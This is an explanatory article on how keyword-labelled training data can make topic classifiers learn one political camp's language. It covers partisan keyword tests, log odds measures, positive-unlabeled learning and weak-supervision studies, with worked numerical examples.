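# Dataset bias in topic-detection classifiers: does the model learn the topic or one group's language?

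## What does a topic classifier learn from, and where does group bias enter?

A topic classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be about a given subject, such as immigration or gun control. Political scientists use topic classifiers to find the posts on one issue in an archive of millions, and a social media platform that wants to show its users less politics needs one to identify which posts to demote. Both uses depend on the program responding to a text's subject, but it may respond instead to the way one political camp writes. In that case it will collect that camp's posts on the issue, along with some of the camp's posts on other subjects, and miss relevant posts from the other camp.

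Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020) tested for this directly in *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*. They used over 7 million tweets from the nine months around the 2016 US presidential election, all by people who followed either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, but not both. They called the Clinton followers Blue and the Trump followers Red, as shorthand for liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors.

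### From labelled examples to a score

Most text classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which a person supplies example texts with the correct answers and an algorithm learns to predict the answer for a new text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give a small example with five film reviews, three negative and two positive. The words "predictable" and "no" each occur once, in negative reviews, and "fun" occurs once, in a positive review. Their algorithm, naive Bayes, turns such counts into probabilities and multiplies them. It rates the new review "predictable with no fun" as about twice as likely to be negative as positive.

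This procedure treats a word as evidence for a class to the extent that the word appeared more often in that class's examples. It doesn't require any knowledge of what a film is. Newer classifiers are neural networks that use word order and context, but when they train on labelled examples, they too learn what counts as the topic from the labels.

### Why researchers start from keywords

Training a classifier for immigration requires both relevant and irrelevant posts. A post is relevant if a person following written guidelines would judge it to concern immigration. Relevant posts are rare. Guo and colleagues' 29 immigration keywords matched 29,649 tweets, about 0.4% of the corpus. At that rate, someone reading tweets at random would read about 240 for each match, or about 240,000 to find 1,000 examples. Having two people rate each tweet would double the number of judgements. Political content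 as a whole is more common. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, estimate that it makes up about 18% of what US users could see from the pages and groups they follow, but any single issue accounts for only part of that.

A keyword list lets researchers label posts without reading them. A script can create keyword-labelled data from thousands of posts in seconds by marking every post that contains a listed word as relevant and a sample of the others as irrelevant.

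Suppose a researcher writes down three keywords, "undocumented immigrant", "asylum" and "refugee". The archive contains, among much else, four posts about immigration (all invented):

| Author | Post | Keyword? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Undocumented immigrants pay taxes too. #ImWithHer | yes |
| Blue | Her asylum hearing got postponed again, that makes three years. #ImWithHer | yes |
| Red | County jail let another illegal alien walk. #MAGA | no |
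| Red | They wade across at night and nobody stops them. Finish the fence! #MAGA | no |

The two hashtags are slogans of the Clinton and Trump campaigns. The script labels the two Blue posts relevant. For irrelevant examples, it randomly draws an equal number of posts without a keyword, as Guo and colleagues did. Most of these will be about subjects like football or dinner, as most of the archive is, and a few will contain a campaign slogan. The two Red posts have no keyword, so they cannot be labeled relevant. If the script draws them, they enter the training data as examples of posts that are not about immigration.

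A classifier trained on thousands of posts labelled this way gives weight to whatever distinguishes the relevant posts from the irrelevant ones. "Asylum" distinguishes them perfectly because the keyword list labels every post containing it as relevant, and *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (2023) identifies this kind of built-in label bias as the main limit on training by word matching. But #ImWithHer also helps distinguish them. If it occurs in 20 of every 100 posts labelled relevant and in 5 of every 100 labelled irrelevant, it is four times as common among the relevant ones, and a classifier that works from counts will treat it as evidence that a post is about immigration.

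When the classifier then scores new posts, the hashtag #ImWithHer raises the score of a reminder about tonight's phone bank, even though the reminder doesn't mention immigration. A new post resembling the fourth one in the table gets no such boost and probably ranks low. The slogan has become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text relevant. This is a special case of spurious correlation, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes informally as a feature useful in training but unreliable in general.

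Researchers have since replaced parts of this pipeline, but they tend to keep the keyword list. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025) searched X for immigration terms used by both camps ("undocumented", "illegal aliens") combined with words for the United States, and collected 8,995,234 posts. They then used a small language model to classify whether each post was about both immigration and the US, which cost $14.66 and left 4,651,275 posts. The model made some mistakes, such as keeping a post about photographing migrating birds, but the larger limitation is that it could only remove posts, not recover any that the search terms had missed.

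In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators rate about 1,500 Reddit posts for each of six subjects, such as race or age. A classifier trained on those ratings can tell "black" the colour from "Black" the racial category. However, all the rated posts came from keyword matches, so the classifier had no examples of people discussing race in words outside the list. Zaman and colleagues used no keywords at this step and had a large language model sort some 187 million Facebook posts into political and non-political. The model was 97% accurate on a test set of 500 posts that they picked by hand, half of them political. Hand-picked posts are probably clearer than average, and a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model misclassifies left-wing and right-wing posts equally often.

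### Three places where bias can enter

Guo and colleagues locate the risk at three junctures: the data source, the definition of relevance, and the choice of model.

The data source is considered the least worrying source of bias, because social scientists usually choose their sources deliberately and know which way those sources lean. A forum whose members lean one way will still supply that side's language, whatever the researcher does afterwards.

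The definition of relevance is harder to check because it depends on someone's judgment. Experts write down keywords or choose typical examples, and their own habits of speech affect the labels. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets on healthcare. The median list had 8 words. Together the lists contained 149 different words, 66% of which only one person had thought of, and no two people produced the same list. Combining many lists might cancel out haphazard omissions, but not necessarily political ones. They also note that political camps rename issues for advantage. Supporters of "gay marriage" came to call it "marriage equality", and opponents of "late-term abortion" call it "partial-birth abortion".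 An expert who knows only one of the names will therefore collect mostly posts from one side.

Experienced teams also leave out relevant keywords. Stier, Bleier and colleagues (2018), in *Systematically Monitoring Social Media*, tracked the 2017 German election with a long list of political keywords that at first left out "flüchtling" (refugee) and "migranten" (migrants), only two years after the refugee crisis. They added the words later and conceded that nobody can work out what share of the relevant posts such a list misses. Di Bona, Fraxanet and colleagues (2024), in *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization*, could measure something close to this share because they had a full 24 hours of Polish Twitter. Their list of party names, politicians and general political terms caught 3,617 of the 7,451 retweets they counted as political, a little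 under half. They found that carefully chosen keywords still gave a representative picture of the political divide, while poorly chosen ones skewed it substantially. In the US case, most of the keywords that Guo and colleagues gathered from experts leaned towards one camp.

The choice of model matters because two algorithms can learn different things from the same labels. Guo and colleagues compared classifiers built on three ways of turning text into numbers. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. ELMo computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. BERT does this too, with a larger network of 110 million adjustable parameters. A large network can pick up subtler signs of the topic and, equally, of the writer's group. In some of their tests, the classifiers reproduced part of the bias in their training data.

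### Topic words, partisan topic words and style words

Whether a classifier should rely on a word depends on the kind of word. "Asylum" is a neutral topic word because it concerns immigration and neither camp used it significantly more than the other in the tweets Guo and colleagues studied. #MAGA is a style word because it marks the author's camp but doesn't refer to immigration. Partisan topic words fall between the two. In the same data, "illegal alien" leaned Red and "undocumented immigrant" leaned Blue.

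*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two quantities that make the difference precise. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if one replaced the word with something else that fits the sentence. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text that lacks both the word and the label would give the text that label. When the label is whether a film review is favourable, the name of the film's director scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge the review but also needs the words around it.

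In the invented posts, #MAGA, like the director's name, doesn't affect the topic. The post about the fence would be just as much about immigration with a different hashtag. But replacing "illegal alien" with "shoplifter" would make the third post about the county jail instead. Judging relevance correctly therefore requires using the phrase, however partisan it is. A topic word isn't always enough to make a post relevant, though. The annotation guidelines of Guo and colleagues count a post as irrelevant if it mentions Syrian refugees without raising an immigration issue, such as a news item about a seven-year-old girl from Aleppo meeting Turkey's president.

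Partisan topic words are both a real signal of the topic and a source of bias. A classifier that ignored "illegal alien" would be worse at detecting posts about immigration. The harm comes from training data that include one camp's term and leave out the other's. Slogans can be borderline cases. #buildthewall is both a campaign chant and an immigration policy, and it belongs with the partisan topic words because the guidelines count a short post with that sort of hashtag as relevant.

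Topic and group language are already mixed in the word vectors that classifiers start from, before anyone writes a keyword list. These vectors place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and words favoured by the same party tend to share contexts. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that in vectors trained on partisan news, the ten nearest neighbours of "deficit" were all Republican-leaning words.

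### Measuring the errors

In a hypothetical test archive, careful hand labelling finds 100 relevant Blue posts and 100 relevant Red posts. A classifier retrieves 60 Blue posts, of which 48 are relevant, and 40 Red posts, of which 32 are relevant.

Precision is the share of retrieved posts that are relevant. It is 0.80 overall (80 of 100) and within each group (48 of 60 for Blue and 32 of 40 for Red), so it doesn't show any difference between the groups. Recall by group is the share of a group's relevant posts that the classifier finds, which is 48 of 100 for Blue but only 32 of 100 for Red.

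Classifiers usually output a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Precision at N is the share of the N highest-scored posts that are relevant. Guo and colleagues set N at 3,000 for immigration and 1,000 for gun control, close to the number of tweets in their test data that matched any of their keywords. To reduce the labelling, they had people judge a random 100 of those N tweets for each model. With 100 judgements, a measured precision of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

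The log odds ratio measures the political lean of the retrieved posts relative to the rest. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of Blue to Red posts among those retrieved, divided by the same ratio among all the others. With 60 Blue and 40 Red retrieved and an even split in the rest, this is ln(1.5 / 1), about 0.41. A positive value means that the retrieved posts lean more Blue than the rest. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical around zero, so 40 Blue and 60 Red would give −0.41.

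Guo and colleagues treat log odds ratios nearer to 0 as better, which is reasonable only if the two camps discuss the subject about equally often. If Blue authors had written 150 of the 200 relevant posts, a flawless classifier would retrieve three Blue posts for every Red one and score ln 3, about 1.10, if the remaining posts were evenly split. The log odds ratio measures the imbalance but doesn't separate the classifier's contribution from a real difference in how much each side discusses the subject.

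Recall by group does separate them, but measuring it takes a lot of work because it requires finding the relevant posts that the classifier missed. When such posts make up 0.4% of an archive, someone has to read hundreds of posts to find each one by hand. Precision at N and the log odds ratio don't require this search, so they are more practical for a corpus of 7 million tweets.

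## How can a keyword's political lean be measured?

If the archive shows each author's camp, a researcher can measure a keyword's political lean before training a classifier by comparing how often Blue and Red authors use it in posts on the subject. For example, if 3% of Blue posts about immigration contain the keyword and 2% of Red posts do, it leans Blue, unless the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

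### A test of two proportions

To rule out chance, Guo and colleagues used a standard statistical test. Suppose the archive holds n₁ relevant Blue posts and n₂ relevant Red posts. The keyword appears in a share p₁ of the Blue posts, a share p₂ of the Red posts, and a share p of all of them together. The test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The numerator is the gap between the camps, and the denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect by chance if both camps used the keyword equally often. Guo and colleagues required 99% confidence, which sets the cut-off at 2.58. A keyword that scores above 2.58 counts as Blue-leaning, one below −2.58 as Red-leaning, and anything in between as neutral. They call this a chi-square test. Squaring z gives the chi-square statistic, but it also removes the sign, which shows which camp the keyword leans towards.

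If each camp has 10,000 relevant posts and a keyword appears in 300 Blue posts and 200 Red ones, p₁ is 0.03, p₂ is 0.02 and p is 0.025. The standard error is about 0.0022, so z is about 4.5 and the keyword leans Blue. With a tenth of the data, the keyword appears in 30 of 1,000 Blue posts and 20 of 1,000 Red ones. Blue authors still use it one and a half times as often, but z falls to about 1.4 and the keyword is classed as neutral. At a fixed ratio, z grows with the square root of the number of posts, so a high score can come from a strong lean in a fairly rare word or a slight lean in a very common one.

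The formula also counts every post separately, so an activist who tweets the same slogan fifty times affects the score as much as fifty people who each tweet it once. This probably inflates the scores of campaign hashtags.

### The scores of 63 expert keywords

Guo and colleagues collected 29 immigration keywords and 34 gun control keywords from people who knew the two subjects. They classed 21 of the 63 as Blue-leaning, 28 as Red-leaning and 14 as neutral. Chance can't explain this, because a 99% test would on average flag fewer than one of 63 keywords if none of them leaned. Some of the scores were:

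| Immigration keyword | z | Gun control keyword | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| #NoBanNoWall | 25.83 | #NoBillNoBreak | 25.05 |
| refugee | 10.37 | guncontrol (one word) | 6.85 |
| undocumented immigrant | 2.61 | gun reform | 6.17 |
| asylum | −1.10 | gun regulation | 0.90 |
| immigration | −8.67 | gun control | −13.09 |
| illegal alien | −23.29 | firearm | −16.45 |

As expected, slogans and "illegal alien" lean heavily. The lean of plain words is more troubling, because someone trying to write a neutral list would probably start with "immigration" and "gun control", and both scored well into the Red range. Plain words may lean partly because they also occur inside partisan phrases. For example, every post with "illegal immigration" (−16.38) also contains "immigration".

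Small changes in a keyword's form can also change its measured lean. "Gun control" leaned Red when written as two words and Blue when written as one, as in a hashtag. "Build the wall" scored −14.31, but "build a wall" scored −0.56 and counted as neutral. "Deport" (−13.52) and "deported" (−11.04) leaned Red, while "deporting" (−2.05) counted as neutral. The published table gives scores without counts, so a reader can't tell whether "deporting" is less partisan than "deport" or just rarer.

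By the test's rule, two of the 28 keywords that Guo and colleagues put in the Red group should be neutral. "Unvetted refugees" and "bansyrianrefugees" both scored −0.48, far inside the neutral range. The phrases do sound Red, and they were probably too rare for the test to detect a lean. Without them, 47 of the 63 keywords leaned, or 75%, which agrees with the "around 75%" in the paper's text.

### The baseline depends on the list

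The test requires the number of relevant posts from each camp, but nobody had labeled the 7 million tweets for relevance. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a post as relevant if it contained any keyword on the list. This is circular, because each keyword's score then depends on which other keywords the experts thought of.

Suppose a list matches 10,000 posts from each camp, and 300 of the posts on each side contain "border security". The phrase scores 0. The researcher then adds a Red slogan she had forgotten, which brings in 5,000 more Red posts, none of which mention border security. The phrase now appears in 3% of the Blue posts and 2% of the Red ones, so its score rises to about 5.1 and it becomes a Blue-leaning keyword, although nobody has changed how they use it.

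Something similar may have affected the score of "immigration". The posts that matched the full list of immigration keywords leaned Blue, with a log odds ratio of 0.51, so the odds of a Blue author were about 1.7 times as high as among other posts. Against that baseline, a word that both camps used at the same rate across all their tweets would score as Red. The −8.67 therefore shows that "immigration" appeared in a larger share of the matched Red posts than of the matched Blue ones, but not necessarily that Red authors used the word more overall.

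Dividing by each camp's total number of tweets would remove the circularity, but every immigration word would then tend to lean towards whichever camp talked about immigration more. Having people label a large random sample would avoid both problems, but it is expensive for a subject this rare.

### Separating the size of a lean from its certainty

It is easier to separate the strength of a word's lean from its frequency. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared several measures on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, common words dominated, with "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one. When they took the ratio of the odds instead, rare words dominated. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times Democrats' odds, which makes sense,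 but for "April" the ratio was 7.4.

One of their remedies is a log odds ratio with a prior. A prior is a stock of imaginary data, added to both camps, in which the camps don't differ. It barely affects a keyword with plenty of real data and pulls the estimate for a keyword with little data towards zero. For posts rather than words, the formula is

δ = ln[ (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a) ] − ln[ (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a) ]

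Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers of Blue and Red posts that contain the keyword, A is the number of imaginary posts added to each camp, and a is the number of those that contain the keyword. In the worked example 2.5% of all the relevant posts contain the keyword, so 1,000 imaginary posts per camp would include 25 with it:

| Relevant posts per camp | With keyword (Blue, Red) | z | Log odds ratio, no prior | Log odds ratio with prior |
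|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300, 200 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 30, 20 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The log odds ratio without a prior measures the size of the lean but not how much evidence supports it. Adding a prior makes the ratio less extreme when the sample is small. It also keeps the ratio finite when only one camp used the keyword, when it would otherwise be infinite.

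Monroe and colleagues took their prior from Senate speeches on all topics. This removed "the", "not" and "of" from the top Republican words on abortion and brought in "infant", "brutal" and "alive". However, they ranked the words by δ divided by its standard error, which is another z score and so again favours common words. Someone choosing keywords should look at δ and its standard error separately. The standard error is approximately √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)], which needs only the same counts. The choice of a is a matter of judgement, and too large a value would hide real leans in rare phrases. The prior also does not fix the circular baseline, because n₁ and n₂ still come from the keyword list.

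### From single words to whole lists

A measure of political lean can only score words that someone has listed. The people whose Obamacare keywords King and colleagues compared also listed keywords for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The result was similar, with 59% of the words each listed by only one person. Nearly all of the words were recognisably about the bombing, so the participants had trouble recalling relevant words, not judging which words were relevant. King and colleagues connect this to a well-established finding in psychology that seeing more than a few items from a set makes it harder to remember the others. The participants' choice of keywords also affected the average tone of the posts retrieved, which ranged from strongly negative to positive.

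A list of only neutral keywords can therefore still lean, if the words missing from it belong mostly to one camp. To detect this, a researcher has to look at the posts that the whole list retrieves. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) did this for Twitter searches by giving every matching tweet a political score and averaging the scores for each query. They tried 25 political queries in December 2015 and found that differently worded searches for the same presidential debate could differ significantly in lean.

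Di Bona and colleagues were able to compare their keywords with a full day of Polish Twitter. They placed each user on a left–right scale according to which politicians the user retweeted. Their broad keyword list caught only about half of the political retweets, but the users it found were spread along the scale much as they were in the full data. They then split the list into a left half and a right half, based on the average position of the posts each keyword matched. Using only one half shifted the result strongly towards that side, because the two camps tended to use different words.

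This is good evidence that a list can miss many posts without leaning much. However, the close match used positions that Di Bona and colleagues had calculated from the full data. When they recalculated the positions from the keyword sample alone, which is all most researchers would have, one camp appeared smaller than it was. The study also covers only general politics on one day in a country with two dominant parties. A list for a single issue has fewer neutral terms available and may be harder to balance.

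### Leans change with time and place

A keyword's score applies only to the archive and period in which it was measured. In Senate debates on judicial nominations, Monroe and colleagues found that "vote" was a Democratic word while Republicans were blocking Bill Clinton's nominees and became a Republican word once Democrats were blocking George W. Bush's. On social media, wording can change in days. King and colleagues describe how people posting under #BostonBombings after the Boston bombing moved to #BostonStrong or #PrayForBoston, so anyone still searching for the first hashtag missed their later posts.

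A keyword's lean in one kind of text also tends to be a poor guide to its lean in another. Yan, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, trained programs to tell Democratic from Republican text using speeches in Congress, partisan news sites or political wikis. The programs did very well on new text from the same source and generally badly on the other sources, though those trained on Congress had some success with the news sites. This is partly because partisan wording can be specific to one debate. When the parties argued over privatising Social Security, Democrats said "private accounts" and Republicans said "personal accounts", but neither adjective would look partisan elsewhere.

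The test can be hard to run at all because social media platforms now differ so much in their users. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, collected about 1.3 million posts from Bluesky and Truth Social in the six months before the 2024 US election. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the news outlets that users linked to averaged −1.34 on Bluesky and +1.25 on Truth Social. On either platform, one camp writes relatively few of the posts, which raises the standard error, so only the largest leans can be detected. Ameen and Healey also point out that lists of partisan keywords and hashtags need constant updating as slang changes.

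Word counts also miss cases where two camps use a word equally often but mean different things by it. *When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich, 2026) compared the contexts of 850 political words in left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit communities from 2008 to 2023. "Lockdown" was associated with "draconian" and "mandates" on the right, and with "hospitalizations" and "distancing" on the left. Over the period, the two sides' use of 119 words grew further apart and their use of 5 grew closer, while chance alone would have produced about 17 of each.

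A keyword's political lean doesn't always drift steadily. *Frankly Speaking* (2026), a study of 10,420 newsletters from members of Congress between 2010 and 2025, found that the gap between the parties' use of election terms rose and fell from year to year. The only year before 2021 in which both parties used "stolen" often enough to compare was 2012, when it referred to things like stolen passports and identity theft. Later it referred to the claim that the 2020 election had been stolen, which Democrats denied and Republicans either asserted or denied. Counting how often each party used the word would miss most of these differences in meaning and stance.

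Even a word as ordinary as "immigrant" appears alongside different words on the left and the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, looked at which words shared a sentence with it on strongly partisan websites. "Border" was prominent on both sides, but "detention" stood out on the left and "illegal" on the right. A search for "immigrant" would therefore collect different surrounding language from each side, even if both used the word equally often.

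## Why does keyword training teach a group's language?

A hypothetical archive shows how a keyword list's bias gets into a classifier. The archive holds 500,000 posts, half by Blue authors and half by Red ones, and each group has written 1,000 posts about immigration. A researcher's keyword list favors Blue authors' language, matching 600 of the relevant Blue posts but only 150 of the relevant Red ones. For simplicity, we assume it matches no irrelevant posts.

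The training data therefore contain 750 posts labelled relevant, and 80% of those are Blue. The researcher draws another 750 posts without a keyword as irrelevant examples, and these split almost evenly between the camps. The relevant examples have a log odds ratio of ln 4, about 1.39. Real keyword lists can produce a skew this large. When Guo and colleagues used only their Blue-leaning keywords, the log odds ratio in the training data was 0.81 for immigration and 2.08 for gun control.

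### How a style word gains weight

Suppose Blue authors use a certain campaign hashtag in 20% of their posts, whatever the subject, and Red authors use it in 5% of theirs. Its share of each half of the training data is

relevant examples: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17

irrelevant examples: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

The first share divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 1.36. A count-based classifier multiplies the odds that a post is relevant by 1.36 if it contains the hashtag, even though the hashtag has nothing to do with immigration. For a Red hashtag with the opposite pattern of use, the ratio is 0.08 / 0.125, or 0.64, so the classifier treats that hashtag as evidence against relevance.

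A single hashtag changes the odds only a little, but a post often contains several signs of its author's group. Naive Bayes multiplies their ratios as if the words were independent. Three Red style words multiply the odds by 0.64³, or about a quarter, while three Blue ones multiply them by 2.5. Two posts with the same topic words could have odds that differ almost tenfold because of style alone.

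Naive Bayes exaggerates the effect here because it counts the three words as separate evidence, when all three indicate the same fact, the author's camp. Even certainty that the author is Red would only justify multiplying the odds by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, and certainty that the author is Blue by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. A model that accounted for the overlap would multiply the odds by about 0.42 for the three Red words, so it would still give Red posts lower scores.

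Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation of why classifiers pick up bias. They add that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, tends to overrate moderately predictive features when the training data are biased and scarce. This may make the problem worse, but the example doesn't depend on it. The ratios of 1.36 and 0.64 are correct for the training data and mislead only because a fifth of the relevant posts there are Red, compared with half in the archive.

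### What the classifier's score estimates

A post without a keyword may still be about immigration, just as a patient whose medical records show no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) surveys methods for this kind of data, in which some positive examples are labelled and everything else is unknown.

The central quantity is the labelling propensity, the chance that a relevant text gets the label. It can vary with the text's features, x, so Bekker and Davis write it as e(x). If only relevant texts get the label, then

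Pr(labelled relevant | x) = e(x) × Pr(relevant | x)

A classifier that treats every unlabelled text as irrelevant learns to estimate the left-hand side. The researcher wants the last term.

Suppose the classifier in the example can recognise a post's subject and its author's camp but can't see the keywords. The propensity is then 0.6 for Blue posts and 0.15 for Red ones. Two posts that are each 90% likely to be relevant get scores of 0.54 if Blue and 0.135 if Red, so a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would find the Blue post and miss the Red one. Even a Blue post with only a 25% chance of being relevant would score 0.15 and outrank that Red post. These scores assume training on the whole archive. Keeping only 750 of the unlabelled posts raises all the scores but doesn't change their order.

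The simplest assumption in this field, called "selected completely at random", is that every relevant text has the same propensity, c. The scores are then too low but in the right order, and dividing them by c corrects them. The example's list matches 750 of 2,000 relevant posts, so c is 0.375. If it had matched 37.5% of the relevant posts in each camp, both of the posts above would have scored about 0.34, and dividing by 0.375 would have restored the 90%. Because the list actually leans toward Blue, the same correction gives 0.36 for the Red post and 1.44 for the Blue one, and a probability can't exceed 1.

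Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that the assumption holds exactly when the labelled texts have the same mix of features as all the relevant ones. It fails here because the labelled posts are 80% Blue and the relevant posts are 50% Blue. They also propose a test for cases where the mix among relevant texts is unknown. It trains a classifier on the labels, treats the highest-scoring unlabelled texts as relevant, and checks whether the labelled texts look like a random draw from the combined set. But if the keyword list favours Blue posts, the classifier ranks them too high, so the combined set probably leans Blue too and the test could miss part of the problem.

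A weaker assumption, "selected at random", allows the propensity to depend on the text's features. Despite the assumption's name, the labelled texts are then a biased sample. Each kind of text is over- or under-represented by a factor of e(x)/c, which is 1.6 for Blue posts and 0.4 for Red ones. Knowing the author's camp changed the odds above by the same factors.

If the researcher knows the propensities, weighting can undo the bias. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that a labelled text with propensity e stands for 1/e relevant ones, so at a propensity of 15%, each labelled Red post would stand for about 6.7. But the labels alone don't reveal the propensities. A list that matches 150 relevant Red posts could be matching 15% of 1,000 or 60% of 250. In the second case, the list would be fair and Red authors would write less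 about immigration. To get around this, the paper assumes that the propensity depends on only some of the features that the classifier uses, such as the author's camp.

### Posts that could never get the label

The 15% is an average over all relevant Red posts. An individual post's propensity, e, is 1 if it contains a keyword and 0 if it doesn't. The method uses 1/e, which is undefined when e is 0, so keyword labels don't meet its requirement that every relevant text have some chance of getting the label.

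Weighting each of the 150 labelled Red posts by 6.7 would bring the Red total up to about 1,000, but every one of those posts would still contain a word from the list, such as "asylum" or "refugee". A post that said only "Finish the fence!" contains no listed word, so it would still be unrepresented. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) make the same point about labelling rules in general in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The texts that a rule covers don't overlap with the texts it doesn't cover, so reweighting can't correct for the missing texts.

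Bekker and Davis describe another condition that would preserve the ranking. If more clearly relevant texts are also more likely to be labeled, the scores stay in the right order even though the propensities differ. This might hold in medicine, where a patient with obvious symptoms is more likely to get a diagnosis. It doesn't hold for a keyword list that leans toward one group's language. A post about deporting "illegal aliens" is as clearly about immigration as one about deporting "undocumented immigrants", but if only the second phrase is on the list, the first post has a propensity of 0 and the second has a propensity of 1.

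### The perfect answer is the keyword list

If a classifier's input includes the keywords, using them to predict the labels is easier than learning about immigration. The classifier can give 1 to every post that contains a keyword and 0 to every other post. In the example, this rule makes no errors on the training data, so no other solution can do better there. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, warn that this can happen when a program estimates relevance and propensity together. The program can explain the data perfectly by setting every propensity to 1 and just predicting the labels, but the resulting model is useless.

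Such a classifier would ignore campaign hashtags, because they add nothing once it has the keywords. It would still have the same bias as the keyword list, with a recall of 60% for Blue and 15% for Red. It would also be unnecessary, since a text search does the same job.

In practice, classifiers often do better than the rules that labelled their training data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, tested this on harder tasks than earlier studies. In one task, which used 209 keyword rules to help sort bank customers' questions into 77 types, a classifier trained only on hand-labelled questions needed more than 1,000 to match one that also learned from the rules. On simpler tasks the advantage can be small. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found that training on about ten hand-labelled examples per class was often enough to match classifiers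 that learned from rules. But when a subject is rare, finding even ten relevant posts requires a lot of reading.

A classifier can only improve on the keyword list if something stops it from matching the list perfectly. Lang and colleagues show this with film reviews. Their rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. They point out that a model with a separate weight for every word can use those two words alone, reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing about other reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on sentence vectors, which summarise a whole text as a list of numbers and blur the individual words, so it couldn't reproduce the rule exactly. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, this classifier did far better than guessing, misjudging at most 16% of the negative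 ones and 29% of the positive ones across five runs.

Their explanation is that many reviews without either word have close paraphrases that contain one. If the classifier gives similar texts similar scores, it can't get most of the unlabelled reviews wrong without also getting many of the labelled ones wrong, which training discourages.

This reasoning suggests that a classifier trained on the archive would recognise Blue posts without a keyword more readily than Red ones. A Blue post without a keyword probably resembles many of the 600 labelled Blue posts, but a Red post about people wading across a river at night closely resembles few labelled posts, so fewer examples raise its score. Lang and colleagues didn't study groups of authors, but their theory gives no reason to expect equal treatment when one group's wording is closer to the labelled texts.

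Stopping training early can also keep a model from fitting the rule's labels perfectly. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million or 100 billion words of general text. They then trained each version on labels from simple rules. Early in this training, the version pretrained on the most text predicted the true labels better than the rule's labels. With more training, it gradually reproduced more of the rule's errors. The versions pretrained on little text fitted the rule's labels sooner and did little or no better than the rule at any point.

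General knowledge of language helps a classifier find a pattern broader than the keywords, but that pattern may not be the topic. The labelled posts in the archive are about immigration, and they are also mostly Blue. Large language models learn both kinds of pattern from general text, and the labels don't show which one the classifier should use.

How the researcher decides when to stop training also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that classifiers clearly outperformed the rules that labelled their training texts when hand-labelled texts guided choices such as the stopping point. When texts labelled by the same rules guided those choices instead, the classifiers were barely better than the rules, and no better than classifiers trained with randomly chosen settings. Someone who checks a topic classifier only against more keyword-labelled posts will therefore tend to prefer the version that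 most closely copies the keyword list.

### Deleting the keywords

If the keywords are too easy a clue, one option is to remove them from the training texts. *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* tested this in 2023 with BERT on news articles, film reviews and posts from 20 old internet discussion groups. The paper is useful historical evidence of how keyword labels mislead a classifier, though today's models are much stronger than BERT.

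Real keywords, unlike those in the invented archive, also match texts on other subjects. Across the six datasets, 11% to 32% of the keyword labels were wrong. For example, the word "windows" put a post about car options such as power windows under computing, and "circuit" put a news item about a circuit judge and an abortion protest under science.

A common way to weed out such errors is to train a classifier on all the labels and keep only the labels it is confident about. This worked badly because the classifier was confident that any text containing "windows" was about computing. When the researchers assigned errors to the same texts at the same rate but at random, the classifier's confidence became a good guide to which labels were correct. A keyword's errors all occur in texts containing that word, so the classifier can learn them as a pattern, which it can't do with random errors.

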